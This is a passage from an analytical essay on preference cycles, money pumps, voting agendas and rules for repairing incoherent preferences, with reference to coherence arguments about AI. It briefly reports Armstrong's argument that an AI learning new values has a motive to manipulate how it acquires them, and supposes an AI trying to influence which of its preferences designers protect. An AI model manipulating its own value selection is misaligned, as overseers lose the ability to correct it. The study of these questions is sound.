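Under this rule, a preference that conflicts with many others is more likely to give way than one involved in a single conflict. This might apply even to a preference as general as a concern for human welfare. Longer cycles reduce this probability. If each of the ten cycles had four links, three other links in a cycle would have to come up first, so t² would become t³ and the probability would fall from 0.73 to about 0.59.

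These figures hold only for a random order. The agent would always keep the shared link if a questioner asked about A and B first, however many cycles the link belonged to, and would always give it up if asked about them last.

### Voting agendas

Political scientists have long studied this effect in committees and legislatures. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, defines an agenda as a specified order in which votes take place. The agenda's effect on the outcome is easiest to see in a Condorcet cycle, where the majority's preferences form a loop although every voter has a consistent ranking. For example, three voters produce a cycle if they rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three criteria can produce a cycle in a single agent in the same way.

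In the example from *The Condorcet Voting Paradox*, a mayor asks a town to choose between A and B, and then between the winner and C. The town ends up with C. If it votes on B and C first, it ends up with A, and if it votes on A and C first, it ends up with B. In each case, the option left out of the first vote wins.

A Model 2 agent facing the mayor's first agenda would choose A over B and then C over A. These choices would commit it to the ranking C, A, B, so it would give up its preference for B over C, the one pair it was never offered. The order that makes C the winner therefore also determines which link the agent gives up.

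Voters may see what the mayor is doing and vote accordingly. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, analyses voters who correctly predict the results of later votes. In one of his agendas, the group first decides whether to adopt C. If it doesn't, it chooses between A and B. The voters foresee that A would beat B, so the first vote is effectively between C and A, and C wins. Putting A or B first instead makes that option win. Foresight changes which position in the order is best, but the order still determines the winner.

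Osborne also proves that such a vote has the same outcome as a game with a single player who has the majority's preferences, even if those preferences are cyclic. The player never faces more than two possibilities at once, so its preferences always determine a choice. This gives a formal basis for comparing a committee with an individual, at least for the choice of a winner.

But the order affects the outcome only where there is a cycle. Osborne shows that, when voters are forward-looking, an option wins under some agenda if and only if it beats every other option directly or through a chain of victories. An option that beats all the others directly wins under every agenda. In Model 2, such an option also finishes first whatever the questioner does. The agent prefers nothing to it, so no link in its favour can be part of a cycle.

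An agent whose preferences form a cycle can give up a preference that all of its criteria support. The preferences over W, X, Y and Z described earlier can come from three voters who rank the options Z, W, X, Y; W, X, Y, Z; and X, Y, Z, W. All three prefer X to Y, but Osborne uses voters of this kind to show that an agenda can still make Y win. Similarly, a single agent may choose using three criteria that all favour X over Y. In the order of offers that makes it give up three preferences, the agent ends up with Y first and X last.

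A trader who can invent new options may have even more power. The McKelvey–Schofield theorem concerns majority votes on proposals, such as budgets, that can vary along several dimensions. According to *agenda manipulation*, someone who can add proposals and choose the order of the pairwise votes can make almost any proposal win. If an agent's choices had a similar structure, a new offer from the trader might create a cycle that includes a link that was in no cycle among the agent's current options.

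This power may seldom be available in real elections. Barbaro and Kurella found cyclical majorities in only one of the 253 elections they examined. Their result does not show how often a person or a machine has cyclic preferences, but it is a reason not to assume that cycles are common just because they are easy to construct.

The mayor's voters keep the same rankings after the vote, so the cycle remains, and a different agenda next year could produce a different winner. A Model 2 agent, however, treats its answers as binding while repairing its preferences, so the first order in which it receives offers has a permanent effect.

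### Path independence

Economists have a condition for choices that don't depend on how someone divides up the options. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for what he called path independence. *Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) expresses the condition in one line. If f(M) stands for what an agent chooses from a menu M, then for any two menus M and N,

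f(M ∪ N) = f(f(M) ∪ N).

The left side is the agent's choice from the two menus combined. On the right, the agent first chooses from M, then adds its choice to N and chooses again. An agent is path independent if the two procedures always give the same result.

An agent whose choices between pairs follow our cycle can't satisfy path independence, which requires its choice from the full menu to match its final choice whichever pair it sees first. If it starts with A and B, it takes A, then compares A with C and takes C. If it starts with B and C, it ends with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends with B.

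A cycle leaves the full menu without a best option. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) notes that preferences provide a best option in every menu if and only if they contain no cycle. When they do contain one, something else has to determine the choice, such as the order in which the options are compared.

Path independence amounts to two conditions, which together are weaker than having a single ranking. First, if an agent chooses an option from a menu, it must also choose that option when some of the others are removed. Second, removing options the agent didn't choose must leave its choice unchanged. Aizerman and Malishevski proved that an agent that always chooses something and meets these conditions acts as if it had several rankings and chose the top option from each.

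The agent with three criteria could therefore become path independent without giving up any of them. It could shortlist the best option on each criterion instead of counting how many criteria favoured each option. From A, B and C, it would shortlist all three. The order of comparison would then make no difference, but the agent would still need a way to choose one option from its shortlist.

Plott's condition applies to an agent with a fixed way of choosing, but the agents in the two models change how they choose. Once either agent has repaired its cycle, it has an ordinary ranking and chooses the same option however the menu is divided. A test done only after the repair would therefore show path independence, and would not reveal that a different sequence of offers could have given the agent a different ranking.

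### What both models assume

Both agents are what the textbook chapter *Why MEU?* calls myopic, meaning that they ignore what a choice will lead to later. Curello and Sinander likewise assume that the committee's vote on a pair doesn't depend on what has happened so far, although they argue that voters who think strategically have good reason to vote sincerely.

An agent that knew which questions were coming could protect the link it cares about most. Suppose the Model 2 agent cares most about its preference for C over A, and knows it will be asked to choose between B and C, then A and B, then A and C. It could give up its preference for B over C by choosing C in the first question. Its first two answers would then leave the choice between A and C open, so it could still choose C.

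Both models also require the agent to remember. The Model 1 agent has to keep track of its losses. Otherwise, it would keep paying until its money ran out, and might then stop without changing any preference. An agent with ten coins and no loss limit stops at the same point as the agent in the first row of the table, holding B and declining to pay for A. An outside observer may not be able to tell whether it has given up a preference or run out of money until someone gives it another coin and it buys A.

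In Model 2, the agent can refuse the last link of a k-link cycle only if it remembers its answers on the other k − 1. An agent that remembered only its two most recent answers could repair a three-link cycle if the three questions were consecutive, but it could never repair a four-link cycle in this way. Its memory would therefore affect which cycles it repaired, as well as which links it gave up.

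This reliance on the past is in tension with the arguments meant to show why cycles are irrational. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments assume that what it is rational to choose at one point doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach, and coins already lost belong to those parts. By that standard, an agent whose preferences are unchanged has no more reason to refuse the eleventh trade than it had to refuse the second. The assumption concerns what is rational, so one can still predict that a real agent will keep count of its losses. But that prediction needs evidence about the agent, which the money-pump argument doesn't provide.

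The order of offers matters so much because both agents repair their preferences locally. Each changes the link involved in the current offer without first comparing it with the others. In Model 1 the agent changes the preference behind whichever trade would break the limit, and in Model 2 it gives up whichever preference comes up too late. An agent that examined the whole cycle first might give up the link it cared about least, which would be the same link whatever the order of the offers.

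## Repair rules that ignore the order of offers

Coherence theorems don't determine which preference in a cycle gives way, and the order of offers doesn't have to either. An agent could choose by a rule that picks the same preference whatever order the offers come in. The obvious basis for such a rule is the strength of each preference.

Suppose the agent would pay up to 5 coins to swap B for A, 3 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap A for C.

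### Strengths that fit no utility function

These numbers can't all be differences in a single utility function, because such differences must add up to zero around the loop, and these add up to 9.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) that exchange rates obey the same condition. A single list of prices fits a set of rates only if nobody can profit by trading around a cycle of three goods.

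A repair that produces a utility function must therefore remove 9 coins from the loop, and repair rules differ in where they remove them.

### Dropping the weakest link

The simplest rule is to drop the weakest preference in the cycle. The agent compares the strengths of all three preferences and gives up C over A. The remaining two, A over B and B over C, give the ranking A, B, C, whichever option the agent starts with and whichever pair it looks at first.

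Voting theorists use the same rule on majority cycles, where the strength of a link is the margin of victory. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, credit Condorcet with anticipating it in the eighteenth century. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) applies Ranked Pairs, a method Tideman published in 1987, to an election with our numbers, in which a beats b by 5 votes, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. Ranked Pairs goes through the victories from largest to smallest and locks in each one unless it would form a cycle with those already locked in. Here it locks in a's victory over b, then b's over c, and ignores c's over a.

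The agent in the previous section that stood by its answers followed almost the same procedure, except that a questioner chose the order in which the agent considered the pairs. Ranked Pairs orders them by strength.

The rule depends only on the order of the strengths, as Holliday and colleagues note for a family of voting methods. Raising the strength of A over B from 5 coins to 500 would not change the result. But if C over A were also worth 3 coins, like B over C, the agent would end up with either A, B, C or C, A, B, depending on which of the tied preferences it took first. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* handles ties by keeping only the preferences that survive under every way of breaking them. Our agent would then keep A over B and leave the other two pairs open.

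An agent that drops its preference for C over A also has to decide how much more it now values A than C. If it settles on 1 coin, reversing the old preference, a trader could pay it 2 coins to swap A for C, then charge it nearly 3 coins to swap C for B and nearly 5 to swap B for A. The agent would lose almost 6 coins each time round, even though its preferences no longer contained a cycle. To prevent this, it has to value A at 8 coins more than C, the sum of the other two strengths. Weakest-link repair therefore takes all 9 coins from one link, which goes from 1 to −8.

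### A fee of two coins

The agent can also end up with A from any start without repairing its preference cycle. Suppose every trade costs 2 coins. The agent pays to trade C for B and B for A, but it refuses to trade A for C, because that swap is worth only 1 coin to it. It pays 4 coins in total if it starts with C, 2 if it starts with B and nothing if it starts with A.

The fee works as a threshold below which preferences have no effect. *Split Cycle* (2020) uses the same idea to measure how incoherent a majority cycle is. The measure is the smallest margin in the cycle, because raising the threshold just above that margin is enough to break the cycle. A higher fee can block stronger links too:

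| Fee per trade | Starts with A | Starts with B | Starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 coin | Keeps trading | Keeps trading | Keeps trading |
| Between 1 and 3 coins | Stops at A | Stops at A | Stops at A |
| Between 3 and 5 coins | Stops at A | Stops at A | Stays at C |
| Over 5 coins | Stays at A | Stays at B | Stays at C |

So the starting point is irrelevant only if the fee is between the strengths of the two weakest links. If the fee is 4 coins, an agent that starts with C keeps it, because trading it for B isn't worth the fee.

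The agent still prefers C to A, and it would start cycling again if the fee fell to half a coin. To stop the cycle, the fee also has to be the same for every trade, as it might be if each swap took a fixed amount of time or fuel. A trader who sets the prices can charge half a coin for C and more for the other options. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a trader be possible, so a fixed fee doesn't defeat it.

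### Spreading the correction

Another way to repair the cycle is to look for the utility function that comes closest to all three strengths at once. The usual measure of closeness is least squares, which means choosing the utilities u(A), u(B) and u(C) that minimise

(u(A) − u(B) − 5)² + (u(B) − u(C) − 3)² + (u(C) − u(A) − 1)².

The solution lowers every link by the same amount, a third of the 9 coins. The strengths become 2, 0 and −2, so A ends up 2 coins above B, and B and C tie. Jiang and colleagues give a shortcut for cases like this, where the agent has compared every pair and all the comparisons count equally. An option's utility is the sum of its margins over the others, divided by the number of options. A is 5 coins ahead of B and 1 behind C, so its utility is 4/3. B and C both come to −2/3. This calculation doesn't use the order of the comparisons.

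The Alignment Forum post *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* proposes a fit of this kind for turning a person's scattered preferences into one utility function. Each preference sets a target distance between two outcomes, equal to its weight, and the best utility function minimises the total deviation from these targets. Oddly, a weak preference for A over C can reduce A's lead. If the agent's other preferences put A 8 coins above C, adding a preference for A over C with a weight of 1 moves them closer together.

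Least squares and weakest-link repair both ignore the order of offers, but they give different results for our agent. Weakest-link repair keeps its preference for B over C, while least squares replaces that preference with indifference. In a three-link cycle, a link survives least squares only if it is stronger than the average of the three, and B over C, at 3 coins, equals the average. If A over B were worth 8 coins instead of 5, the average would rise to 4 and least squares would rank C above B, even though the agent's comparison of B with C had not changed. Condorcet similarly objected that a voting rule devised by his colleague Jean-Charles de Borda used votes about a third candidate to settle the contest between two others. Borda's rule ranks options in the same way as least squares when every voter ranks all of them.

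The two repairs can also rank different options first. If the strengths were 2, 5 and 1, weakest-link repair would still put A first, but least squares would put B first. Jiang and colleagues report a theorem by Saari and Merlin that each of the corresponding voting rules always ranks the other's first option above the other's last, but the two rankings don't have to match in any other way.

No coherence theorem settles this disagreement, because both repairs leave the agent with a utility function over A, B and C.

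### Grounds for choosing a rule

Measured in coins, weakest-link repair is no smaller a change than repairing either of the other links. An agent that changes only one link has to lower it by 9 coins, whether from 5 to −4, from 3 to −6 or from 1 to −8. Least squares also removes 9 coins in total, so it is better only if one large change is worse than several smaller ones that add up to the same amount. Weakest-link repair is better if the strength of the overridden preference matters most, because it overrides a preference of 1 coin instead of 3 or 5.

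Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, reconstructs a better argument from Condorcet. Suppose voters are trying to judge which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about any pair, and all the judgements are independent. In Condorcet's example, sixty voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Young counts the pairwise votes that agree with each possible ranking. The ranking b, c, a has the most, with 104 out of 180, so it is the most likely to be correct. It overturns only the narrowest victory, a over b. Young shows that when three options form a cycle, the most likely ranking always breaks it at the narrowest victory.

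The argument doesn't extend to every cycle in a larger set of options. Suppose an agent would pay 3 coins to swap B for A. It also ranks each of four other options 5 coins below B and 1 coin above A, which creates four cycles that share the link A over B. Dropping the weakest link in each cycle means giving up four preferences worth 1 coin each. Young's general rule is to keep the cycle-free set of links with the greatest total strength. Under that rule, the agent should give up A over B, which loses 3 coins' worth of preference instead of 4.

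The argument also may not apply to a single agent. A large majority is good evidence because it combines many independent judgements, but an agent might pay a great deal for something it has misjudged. There may also be no true ranking to discover. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* points out that when people compare options on several qualities, the correct answers may themselves form a cycle.

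Least squares has a similar justification. It gives the most likely utilities if the strengths are measurements of real differences in utility and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average. Jiang and colleagues judge how far to trust the result by how much the fit leaves unexplained. The squares of our agent's three strengths add up to 35, and the fitted utilities account for only 8 of that. When the cyclic part of the data is this large, they see no reason to think the fitted ranking is more informative than the cycle, so by their test least squares hasn't uncovered a hidden ranking in this agent.

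The better rule may also depend on what one wants to estimate. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), Young found that Condorcet's method identifies the most likely ranking, while Borda's method sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), Borda's method has this advantage when the votes are noisy enough.

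Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asks which voting rules give the most likely correct outcome under some assumption about how voters make mistakes. Every voting rule does if that assumption is unrestricted, but only some common rules do if votes must be independent given the correct outcome. Pointing to voters' mistakes therefore can't justify a rule without specifying what kind of mistakes to expect.

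### Protected links

An agent might instead decide in advance to keep certain links. It could lock those in first and then add the others from strongest to weakest, as in Ranked Pairs. If it protects C over A, it locks in that link, then A over B, and drops B over C. Its ranking is C, A, B wherever it starts, whereas weakest-link repair puts C last. Protecting only one of the other two links would make no difference, because weakest-link repair keeps both anyway.

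| Repair | A over B | B over C | C over A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | None (cycle) |
| Drop the weakest link | 5 | 3 | −8 | A, B, C |
| Least squares | 2 | 0 | −2 | A, then B and C tied |
| Protect C over A | 5 | −6 | 1 | C, A, B |

A weak link may deserve protection because willingness to pay may not reflect which preferences an agent wants to keep. A smoker might pay a lot for a cigarette and very little to avoid one, yet hope to keep the preference for avoiding them. Protecting a link resembles the entrenchment ordering in belief revision.

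A rule can also protect a preference partially. Jiang and colleagues let some comparisons carry more weight than others in the least-squares fit. If C over A has weight w and the other two comparisons each have weight 1, the fit lowers C over A by 9/(2w + 1) coins, so the agent still prefers C to A only if w is greater than 4. At a weight of 3, this preference gives way even though it counts three times as much as either of the others.

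The outcome then depends on who chooses the protected links or the weights. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* lists several ways pressure towards coherence might reach an AI system: the system might reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might make it more coherent, or coherent systems might have an advantage over others. A designer could protect a link that the system would have dropped on its own. The system might also try to influence the choice. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argues that an agent which acts on its current values while learning new ones has a motive to manipulate how it acquires them. An agent that prefers C to A could have a similar motive to get that preference protected.

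The repair rule therefore decides which preference gives way, and the order of offers matters only under some rules. It matters for the agents in the previous section, which had a loss limit or stood by their earlier answers, but not for an agent that compares fixed strengths across the whole cycle or has decided in advance which preferences to protect.

### How order comes back

An agent that tries to drop its weakest preference may still be affected by the order of offers if it measures strengths one at a time. Suppose it has 4 coins and can learn the strength of a preference only by seeing how much it pays to act on it, and a trader always charges the most it will pay. If it starts with A, it pays 1 coin to exchange A for C and 3 to exchange C for B, and then has nothing left to pay for A. It records strengths of 1, 3 and 0, so it drops A over B, which is really its strongest preference,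 and ranks the options B, C, A. If it starts with C, it pays 3 coins for B and its last coin for A, and has nothing left to pay for C. It therefore drops C over A and ranks the options A, B, C. It could have avoided the problem by working out all three prices before spending anything.

Strengths may also change with experience. Suppose that any agent that has held C learns that swapping A for C is worth 6 coins, not 1. With a fee of 2 coins a trade, an agent that starts with A or B settles on A and never tries C. Its strengths stay at 5, 3 and 1, so weakest-link repair gives it the ranking A, B, C. An agent that starts with C has strengths of 5, 3 and 6. Its weakest link is B over C, so the same rule gives it the ranking C, A, B. This is one way to get the outcome Grace thinks plausible, in which one person's values could end up in different places after reflection, depending on somewhat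 arbitrary features of how the reflection went.

The result can also depend on order if the agent finds its cycles one at a time. Suppose the strengths are again the original 5, 3 and 1, and there is a fourth option, D, which the agent has not compared with B. The agent would pay 4 coins to swap C for D and half a coin to swap D for A. This creates a second cycle: A over D, D over C and C over A. If the agent finds the original cycle first, it drops C over A, which breaks both cycles, and it still prefers A to D. If it finds the new cycle first, it drops A over D, the weakest preference in that cycle. It then finds the original cycle and drops C over A as well.

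Two of the voting methods avoid this problem, but they treat A over D differently. Under Ranked Pairs, the agent considers A over D last, after rejecting C over A, so it keeps A over D. Under the method defined in *Split Cycle*, the agent marks the weakest link in every cycle before discarding any, so it discards both C over A and A over D. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* describes a four-candidate election in which the two methods differ in the same way. Even when the order of offers makes no difference, then, whether the agent keeps a preference worth half a coin can depend on which version of weakest-link repair it uses.

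## Agents that repair their preferences before anyone exploits them

A capable agent could foresee the trades that would exploit its preference cycle and repair the cycle beforehand, in which case the order of the offers might not matter. But an agent that foresees a money pump can often protect its money without repairing the cycle, keeping all three preferences.

### Foresight without repair

An agent that foresees the simple pump pays one coin for B and then stops. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz argues that an agent that reasons backwards like this always stops before trading all the way around the cycle, however many options the cycle contains. The agent still has all its cyclic preferences, so none of them has given way.

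The agent is protected only against the offers it foresaw. Suppose the trader returns the next morning with three more offers that the agent didn't expect. The agent now holds B, so it pays a coin for A and stops. On the third morning it pays a coin for C. Although the agent reasoned correctly each day, in three days it has gone once round the cycle and lost three coins.

Rabinowicz also found a pump that works on an agent that knows about every offer. The trader makes one offer in each of three rounds, and repeats any offer the agent refuses. In the last round the agent will trade, because it prefers what is offered and no more offers will follow. In the second round it therefore expects to trade once more whatever it does now, so accepting takes it one step further round the cycle for one more coin, which it prefers. In the first round, accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads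 to two, so the agent is choosing between C with three coins gone and A with two coins gone. It prefers C to A by more than a coin, so it accepts, and ends up paying three coins for the C it already had. It could have kept C for free by refusing every offer, but it knows that it would accept a later one.

Adding rounds makes things worse, because the agent trades in every round. It also changes what the agent ends up holding, which is C after three rounds, B after four, and A after five.

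This reasoning requires the agent to trust that it would act rationally even after irrationally refusing an offer, and critics of backward induction doubt that it should. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this doubt with the trap in which the agent pays at once to keep what it has. Every move that backward induction recommends in this trap ends the trading, so the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. They also lengthen the trap until the agent pays over a million dollars at the first offer. Each refusal would bring an offer that costs one cent less, but for an option the agent likes less, so it never finds refusing worthwhile.

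None of these payments changes a link. Backward reasoning is a way of acting on preferences, and it takes them as given.

Rabinowicz doesn't even think the losses show that the agent is irrational. He compares the agent to a married couple who share their money but make decisions separately. Suppose the couple starts with C, the wife prefers B to C and C to A, and the husband prefers A to B. A trader can sell B to the wife, A to the husband and C to the wife. The couple will have paid three times to get back to C, although neither of them has a preference cycle. Rabinowicz thinks an agent at different times may be as loosely connected as the couple, and that better self-control would be desirable but not rationally required. On that view, an agent could understand the pump perfectly and still not be rationally required to give up any preference in the cycle.

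### Plans that select a link

The philosopher Ned McClennen recommended a different response, which he called resolute choice. The agent chooses a plan because of its outcome and then follows it. Rabinowicz gives an example in which the agent plans to trade twice and then stop, which leaves it with A and two coins poorer. The third offer would replace A with C, which the agent preferred when it made the plan. On McClennen's account, adopting the plan changes the agent's evaluations, so it prefers A by the time the third offer arrives.

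In this case, the agent's plan determined which preference it reversed. If it had planned to stop at B, it would have reversed its preference for A over B. If it had planned to keep C, it would have reversed its preference for B over C.

Gustafsson separates this from a version of resolute choice in which the agent follows its plan while still preferring to deviate. That agent keeps the link but refuses to act on it. He thinks it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the time. He also objects to the version in which the agent revises its preferences. If the agent can do this at the first offer, revising is one of its options, so it no longer faces the original decision problem. This is a fair objection to a defence of cyclic preferences, but it matters less for forecasting what an agent with this extra option would do.

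Such an agent can't choose the plan with the best outcome, because a cycle has no best option. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if none of its options is worth choosing when all of them are available, and a resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan to adopt. In a benign cycle, at least one option is worth choosing from the full set. For example, if each of three options beats the next in the cycle on two of three criteria, in a symmetric pattern, all three may be equally worthy of choice. The agent then has to pick a plan arbitrarily. Two agents with the same cycle and the same foresight could end up with different rankings because they broke a tie differently, even though the order of offers had no effect.

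An agent might have better grounds for its plan if it considered which choices lay ahead. With the strengths used earlier (5 coins for A over B, 3 for B over C and 1 for C over A), an agent that expects to face each pair once loses least, by its present standards, by giving up C over A. But if it expects to choose between A and C ten times and to face each of the other pairs once, giving up C over A costs it 10 coins' worth, and B over C becomes the cheapest to give up, at 3. The agent hasn't received any offers yet, so its choice depends on which offers it expects, not on the order in which they arrive.

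### Contracts between subagents

An agent may also respond to a cycle by suspending some of the preferences in it, which can leave preferential gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that an agent with gaps will tend to fill them in advance. They model the agent as a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking. The group makes a trade only if no subagent vetoes it.

Suppose John and David have to agree on a pizza. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each of the other two, which leaves gaps in their joint preferences. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would rather have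 pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each promises to allow the swap he would otherwise veto.

One of the promises may lead to a larger loss than the other, because one swap may come up more often. Wentworth and Lorell address this by making the promises random. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 40% chance that someone offers them anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is an 80% chance that someone offers them pepperoni.

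| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both always allow the swap | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| John always allows it, David half the time | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Both of them prefer the agreement in the last row to vetoes, because it moves 20 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

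But other agreements would also leave both of them better off. Suppose each scores his favourite of the three pizzas 2, his second choice 1 and his last choice 0. If John always keeps his promise, David's promise can take effect with any probability between one quarter and one, and neither of them will be worse off on average than if they used their vetoes. John wants this probability as high as possible and David wants it as low as possible. If David's promise takes effect, their joint ranking is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. If it doesn't, pepperoni and anchovy remain level above mushroom. The probability that pepperoni ranks alone at the top therefore depends on how well each of them bargains. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their argument leaves this kind of bargaining problem unsolved.

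Oddly, the contract can reverse preferences that an agent had only suspended to break its cycle. Suppose the agent kept its preference for A over B and suspended those for B over C and C over A. Its preferences now have the same structure as John and David's, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as B and anchovy as C. If both promises take effect, the agent will swap B for C and C for A, so its ranking is A, C, B, which reverses both suspended preferences. The agent that stood by its answers could not have reached this ranking under any order of questions.

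### Planning around the gaps

Thornley, who denies that coherence theorems of the kind AI writers cite exist, objects that John and David lose out because they use their vetoes without looking ahead, which gaps alone don't force anyone to do. Under his policy, an agent never settles for an option worse than one it has already turned down or one it will be able to get. If John and David have mushroom and know that an offer of pepperoni will follow anchovy, they can plan to accept both swaps and end up with pepperoni without filling either gap.

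If they don't know about the later offer, they may keep the mushroom pizza and miss the pepperoni. But Thornley points out that they won't know they have missed anything, so they have no motive to change their preferences.

Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades will come. Thornley responds by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. If there is an even chance that pepperoni will follow anchovy, the agent is choosing between mushroom and a gamble on the other two, and it may have a gap between those options too. Then neither choice is a mistake by the agent's own standards. One critic would still call keeping the mushroom pizza a mistake, because the gamble can't leave the agent with anything it ranks below mushroom and might leave it with something it ranks higher. Thornley argues that this standard would generate preference cycles, which the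 critic disputes.

Filling a gap in advance doesn't always help an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose it has a gap between mushroom and anchovy and will face one of two series of offers, each with probability one half. In one series, choosing anchovy leads to an offer of a better mushroom pizza. In the other, choosing mushroom leads to an offer of a better anchovy pizza. If the agent chooses mushroom with probability p, the probability that it misses the better version of what it took is

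0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The value of p makes no difference. If the first series had a probability of 0.6, committing to anchovy would reduce the chance of a miss to 0.4. So when filling the gap helps, how the agent should fill it depends on which offers it expects.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply to Wentworth and Lorell, proposes a planning rule similar to Thornley's and proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof assumes that no strict preference belongs to a cycle. It therefore covers an agent that has replaced enough of the preferences in its cycle with gaps, but not one that still has the cycle.

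*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the rule doesn't gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, even if the agent's earlier choices rule out more and more of its later ones. It gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule hasn't acquired a preference. Some gaps may close in practice if new options take an agent by surprise, although the paper proves a permanent limit on how far this can go. A commenter on the paper replied that the rule merely moves all the narrowing to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

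The commenter's point seems right about behaviour, even if the mule has no new preference. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had a ranking. The rule allows it to pick any of several plans, so the outcome is as open as it was under the contract.

### Gaining preferences without closing a cycle

Some alignment researchers use the veto model to describe how preferences form. In their example, a man who grows up in Manchester supports United and would refuse to switch to Liverpool, but if he had grown up in Liverpool, he would have refused to switch to United. One could say either that his upbringing changed his preferences or that he always had a preferential gap between the clubs and sticks with whichever he started with. Either way, his loyalty is path dependent, even though the example involves no preference cycle or trader.

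The same researchers describe two opposing pressures on such an agent. One is a reason to form preferences where it has gaps, because its subagents' vetoes can make it miss gains. If someone offers the agent a dollar to switch from A to B and another dollar to switch back, it could end up with A again and two dollars richer, but one subagent or another vetoes each switch. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each look after themselves do worse than two who cooperate. They expect cooperation to be more likely if the subagents deal with one another indefinitely, can make binding commitments or are very similar.

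However, an agent that fills a gap in its preferences without checking the others may complete a cycle. If it lacks the resources to check them all, it may be safer leaving the gap.

### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to reform

Grace raises a more basic doubt in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* An agent in a money pump loses money through a series of swaps that it considers improvements, and she asks why it should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can trade $2 for the apple and then the apple for $1 without objecting to either swap, and repeated swaps can take it almost anywhere. It could then judge that becoming more coherent would be better, or equally that becoming less coherent would be. Grace notes that people do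 seem to become more coherent over time, and asks why.

An agent with our cycle faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It prefers C to C with three fewer coins, which counts against going around the cycle, but three other preferences recommend the three trades. The agent could reasonably trust the first preference over the other three, because C with fewer coins is simply worse, whereas each swap involves weighing one thing against another. But the agent must already care about that distinction, because nothing in the cycle makes it do so.

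One commenter on Grace's question suggests that an agent could limit the damage by refusing most trades between the incoherent part of its values and the rest, as people do with things they hold sacred. Such an agent might never need to reform. Another commenter compares the pressure towards coherence to a market where many people are looking for price differences to exploit. *Agency and Coherence* similarly argues that an incoherent agent on its own falls into traps only when they happen to arise, but coherent agents will look for its weaknesses. It adds that machine learning models mostly train alone, where this pressure is weaker.

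Exploitation by others partly answers Grace's question, because it can make incoherent agents poorer or rarer even if they see no reason to change. It doesn't favour changing one preference over another, since reversing any of the three would stop the losses equally well.

Which preference gives way matters because reversing one preference in a three-option cycle can put any of the options at the top, depending on which preference is reversed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* compares a creature that values a red ball twelve times as much as a blue one with a creature that values them inconsistently, and describes the two as very similar except that the consistent one wastes a little less. This is plausible if the inconsistent creature's valuations stay close to that ratio, but much less plausible if its preferences form a cycle.

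### The order of reflection

An agent that repairs its own preferences has no questioner to present pairs of options, but it still has to consider the pairs in some order. If it treats each conclusion as settled, it gives up whichever preference in a cycle it considers last, as did the agent that stood by its answers.

This is most likely in an agent that has many options and finds each comparison laborious. A thousand options contain 166,167,000 sets of three, any of which might form a cycle. A program with all its preferences stored in a table could check them quickly, but an agent that had to deliberate about each comparison would repair only the cycles it happened to notice. Someone who talked to it while it was reflecting could influence the result by choosing which conflict to mention first.

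But unlike in trading, an agent that is reflecting can start again. It can consider its preferences in one order, note the result, and try another order without having paid or given up anything. If it noticed that the results differed, it might decide to keep only the links that survived every order. In our cycle, each link comes last in some orders, so none would survive every order, and the agent would be left with no preference among the three options. To keep even one link without relying on order, it would need other information, such as the strengths of the links or a list of links to protect.

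A thoughtful agent might also choose to begin with the link it cares about most. That link would then survive, but only because the agent already gave it priority. And if the agent compares the whole cycle by a fixed rule before changing anything, the order of its thoughts makes no difference. So the claim that the order of reflection replaces the order of offers holds for agents that find their conflicts piecemeal and don't revisit what they have settled. This makes those agents harder to predict, because an observer can record a series of offers more easily than a series of thoughts.

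### Why each repaired ranking would last

The agent will have a reason to keep whichever ranking it reaches. Suppose it ranks the options A, B, C, from best to worst, and someone offers to change its ranking to B, C, A for free. The agent expects to choose between two of the three options later, with each pair equally likely. After the change, it would choose B over A and C over A, so in two cases out of three it would get the option it currently likes less. In the third case, it would choose B over C with either ranking. By its current ranking, the change can only do harm, so it would pay something to prevent it.

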